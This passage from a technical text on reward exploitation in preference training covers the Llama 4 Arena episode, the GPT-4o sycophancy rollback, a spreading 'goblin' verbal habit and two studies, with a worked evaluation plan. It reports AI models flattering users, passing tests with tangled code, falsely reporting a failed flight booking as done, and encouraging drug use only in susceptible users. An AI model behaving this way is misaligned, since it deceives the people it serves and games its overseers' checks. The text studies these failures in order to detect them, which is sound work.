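In April 2025, Meta published a Chatbot Arena result for Maverick, a new Llama 4 model. The version on the site wasn't the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena, which runs the site, called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and criticised Meta for not making that clearer. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that Llama 4's answers in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Several older models outranked the downloadable version when it was rated on the same site.

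Meta had some defence, since the Arena's rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, the company's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

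None of this shows whether Meta trained the model against a reward learned from Arena votes, but the effect on voters is the same either way. Voters are right to prefer headings and bullet points if these make an answer easier to use, but the votes contain label error if voters prefer them because they look thorough.

A developer can also exploit votes without training on them, by testing many models and publishing the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena before the Llama 4 release. It also found that the Arena let a few companies withhold the scores of variants they chose not to release. This is best-of-n applied to models instead of responses. If 27 variants were equally good and each took part in about 1,200 comparisons, each score would have a standard error of about 10 points, and the highest score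 would on average be 20 points too high by chance. A model that was really 20 points better than another would win 53% of their head-to-head comparisons.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data in the training set from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as the models fitting the Arena rather than becoming more capable in general. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, but the controlled experiment doesn't depend on their view of how the Arena is run. A team that uses Arena votes as its reward should not also use an Arena ranking as proof of success.

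### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

A sycophantic model agrees with users or praises them when an honest answer would do neither. This behaviour earns reward if raters like being told they are right. One sign of it is that the model's answer to a factual question changes with the opinion the user expresses. Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) documented sycophancy and found some evidence that RLHF contributes to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues cite both studies in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), but note that it is still unclear how much sycophancy comes from preference training and how much from pretraining.

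The best-documented case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then published two accounts within days of each other. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed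 that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose the old reward scores a flattering reply 0.06 below a frank one, and three separate changes each add 0.03 to the flattering reply's score. Any one change still leaves the flattering reply with the lower score, but all three together put it 0.03 above the frank one. At a KL weight of 0.1, training on the old reward would cut the odds of flattery by almost half, while training with all three changes would raise them by about a third.

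OpenAI had tested the update before release. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' concerns, and released the update.

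The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included thumbs ratings, which the new reward signal was also built on. If users reward flattery, the reward and the test's ratings will rise together. The problem is mainly label error, since a person can sincerely like a reply that doesn't serve them. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward, so fitting error may also have contributed.

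In its second account, OpenAI said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, so the harm went beyond embarrassment. It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Neither account includes measurements of how such replies affected users.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers and fuller release notes. The first account had also included a plan to weight long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback. This plan bears most directly on the reward itself, because the other changes only improve the chance of catching a bad policy after training.

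### A verbal habit that spread

Some exploitation is harmless in any single reply and becomes visible only across many replies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models started using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

The main clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI's investigators compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher.

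The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only to responses with it. OpenAI attributes this to some rewarded outputs ending up in later training data, where the model learned the habit again by imitation. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too.

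OpenAI doesn't say whether this reward came from human comparisons, so nobody outside the company can tell whether raters liked goblins or a reward model only scored responses as if they did. The investigation still shows how to trace a model's habit to its cause. A team can count words before and after each update, find the prompts where a word has become common, and check which reward is higher when it appears. For the housing association, a sudden rise in "urgent" or "as discussed" would be worth tracing the same way.

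### Persuasive wrong answers

A policy can also earn reward by making its mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote short programs. They trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

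They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with up to three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with up to ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues counted false approvals, in which an evaluator accepted a wrong output, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

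| | Questions, task reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| False approvals before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approvals after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with invented statistics or selected quotations. The evaluators had little chance to check because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 14 minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

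The programming result isn't evidence about learned rewards, because its reward came from coded tests. A program earned reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The trained model learned to cheat by writing tangled code that passed simple tests. This also fooled the evaluators, who mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

The question-answering result has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. They scored each argument from only the question and the two possible answers, so they could reward plausibility but not truth. The code also cut the policy's passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what was left.

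Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the reward model and the policy the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but removed the passage from the reward model and shortened the policy's copy again, accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the human study or test the other question-answering reward, so they haven't shown that false approvals would stay level in a sound setup. Wen told them that the reward model lacked the passage by design, because the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either, but Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention this.

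The critique does not undermine the human measurements, which show that a policy trained only to sound right became better at fooling people in a hurry. But the study doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF produces such a policy, since a developer would normally let the reward model read the passage. In the arm with the task-specific reward, the people who supplied the labels had no time limit, but the reward model could not read the passage it needed to predict those labels. Fitting error therefore probably allowed the exploitation, and the evaluators' three-minute limit then hid it. A reward model that scored summaries without reading the tenant's letter would create the same pressure to sound right.

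The critics also accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. Carroll had helped lead the study by Williams and colleagues, which tested that incentive with user feedback.

### Different behaviour for susceptible users

Paid raters usually judge other people's conversations, so the policy can't adapt to the person rating its reply. But when users rate their own conversations, their messages can reveal whether they are easily persuaded. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already tuned for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, which learns from single ratings instead of pairs and, like DPO, needs no separate reward model.

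In one setting, a user asked for help booking a flight and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure tended to get a bad rating, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about problems such as drug use and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the behaviour. The model learned to give such replies within a few rounds of training.

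The researchers then changed the second setting so that only some users were susceptible and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave almost everyone else appropriate advice.

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective explains why so few susceptible users are enough. It sets the reply probabilities for each prompt from the rewards for that prompt alone, so the share of prompts from susceptible users doesn't affect them. A model takes longer to learn about a rarer group, but the highest-scoring reply to that group stays the same. KTO optimises a different formula, but it also lets a model learn different replies to different prompts.

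Average scores are almost useless for detecting exploitation that affects only a small share of users. Suppose a trained model ties with the original for 98% of users and loses every comparison for the other 2%. Its win rate is 49%, and 500 comparisons are too few to distinguish that from 50%. In the experiment, when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

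Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to stop claiming success and start talking users out of the trip, which was harder for the judge to detect as harmful.

These users were AI models instructed to reward harmful replies, so the study shows what training does if some people reward such replies, but not how many real people would. The cause is label error, because the ratings recorded what a user liked before learning that there was no flight. The developer can best look for exploitation in the training conversations, by grouping users according to how they rate and then reading the replies each group received. Outsiders can't do this, because they don't know which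 cues the model has learned.

### The final check

The stopping procedure ended with 500 blind comparisons between the chosen copy and the best prompted baseline. Suppose the copy wins 300 of them, or 60%. Before releasing it, the housing association should find out why the judges preferred it.

**Length.** The association sorts the same comparisons by the difference in length.

| The trained model's summary is | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate |
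|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 words longer | 300 | 205 | 68% |
| Within 10 words | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| More than 10 words shorter | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 500 | 300 | 60% |

In the 150 comparisons where the two summaries are of similar length, the win rate falls from 60% to 50%. But a sample that small has a margin of error of eight points, and those letters may be unusual. A better test is to change the baseline's prompt so that its summaries are as long as the trained model's, then run another 500 comparisons on new letters. At ten minutes each and $20 an hour, the judges cost about $1,670. If the result is again close to 50%, a prompt that asks for longer summaries does as well as the training.

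The longer summaries may be more useful even if there is a tie at equal length, since the extra words may have contained the deadline. The association can count how many summaries state everything the tenant asked for. If the longer summaries state more, staff are better off with them and the association should change the prompt. If they don't, the judges were rewarding length itself, and the association should keep the shorter ones.

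People often learn what a good output looks like from training a model, so the baseline's prompt is worth revising afterwards. If the trained model's summaries win because they open with the tenant's request, the association can add that instruction to the prompt and compare again.

The judges should again be new people with time to read the letter, but effort alone isn't enough. Wen and colleagues' evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's and still made more mistakes. A few experienced staff should also use the system freely for a day and write down anything that bothers them. If they are uneasy despite a good win rate, the association should investigate before release, as OpenAI concluded it should have done itself.

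**Verified answers.** False approvals can be measured on any task where someone can establish the truth. The association takes 250 letters with a late deadline and has the baseline and the trained model each summarise them. Raters working at normal speed mark each summary as right or wrong, then specialists check it against the letter. If 40% of the summaries are wrong, there are 100 wrong ones from each system. If raters approved 30% of the baseline's wrong summaries and 50% of the trained model's, the difference would be well outside the margin of error of about 13 points. It would mean that the trained model's mistakes were harder to spot, even if it made no more of them.

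**Delayed outcomes.** The last test measures whether tenants have to write again because staff missed something. The association randomly assigns each new letter to the trained model or the prompted baseline and compares how often this happens. If the rate is 10% with the baseline, the association needs about 3,200 letters per system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. At 200 letters a day, collecting them takes 32 days, plus the time tenants take to write back. The association should look separately at tenants who are more likely to be harmed by a bad summary, such as those facing eviction.

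Few teams will want to wait that long before release, and they don't have to if they start with a small share of the letters and can switch back. The housing association should also keep the prompted baseline running on some letters afterwards, so that it has a current comparison each time it updates the model and a working system to return to if the update goes wrong.
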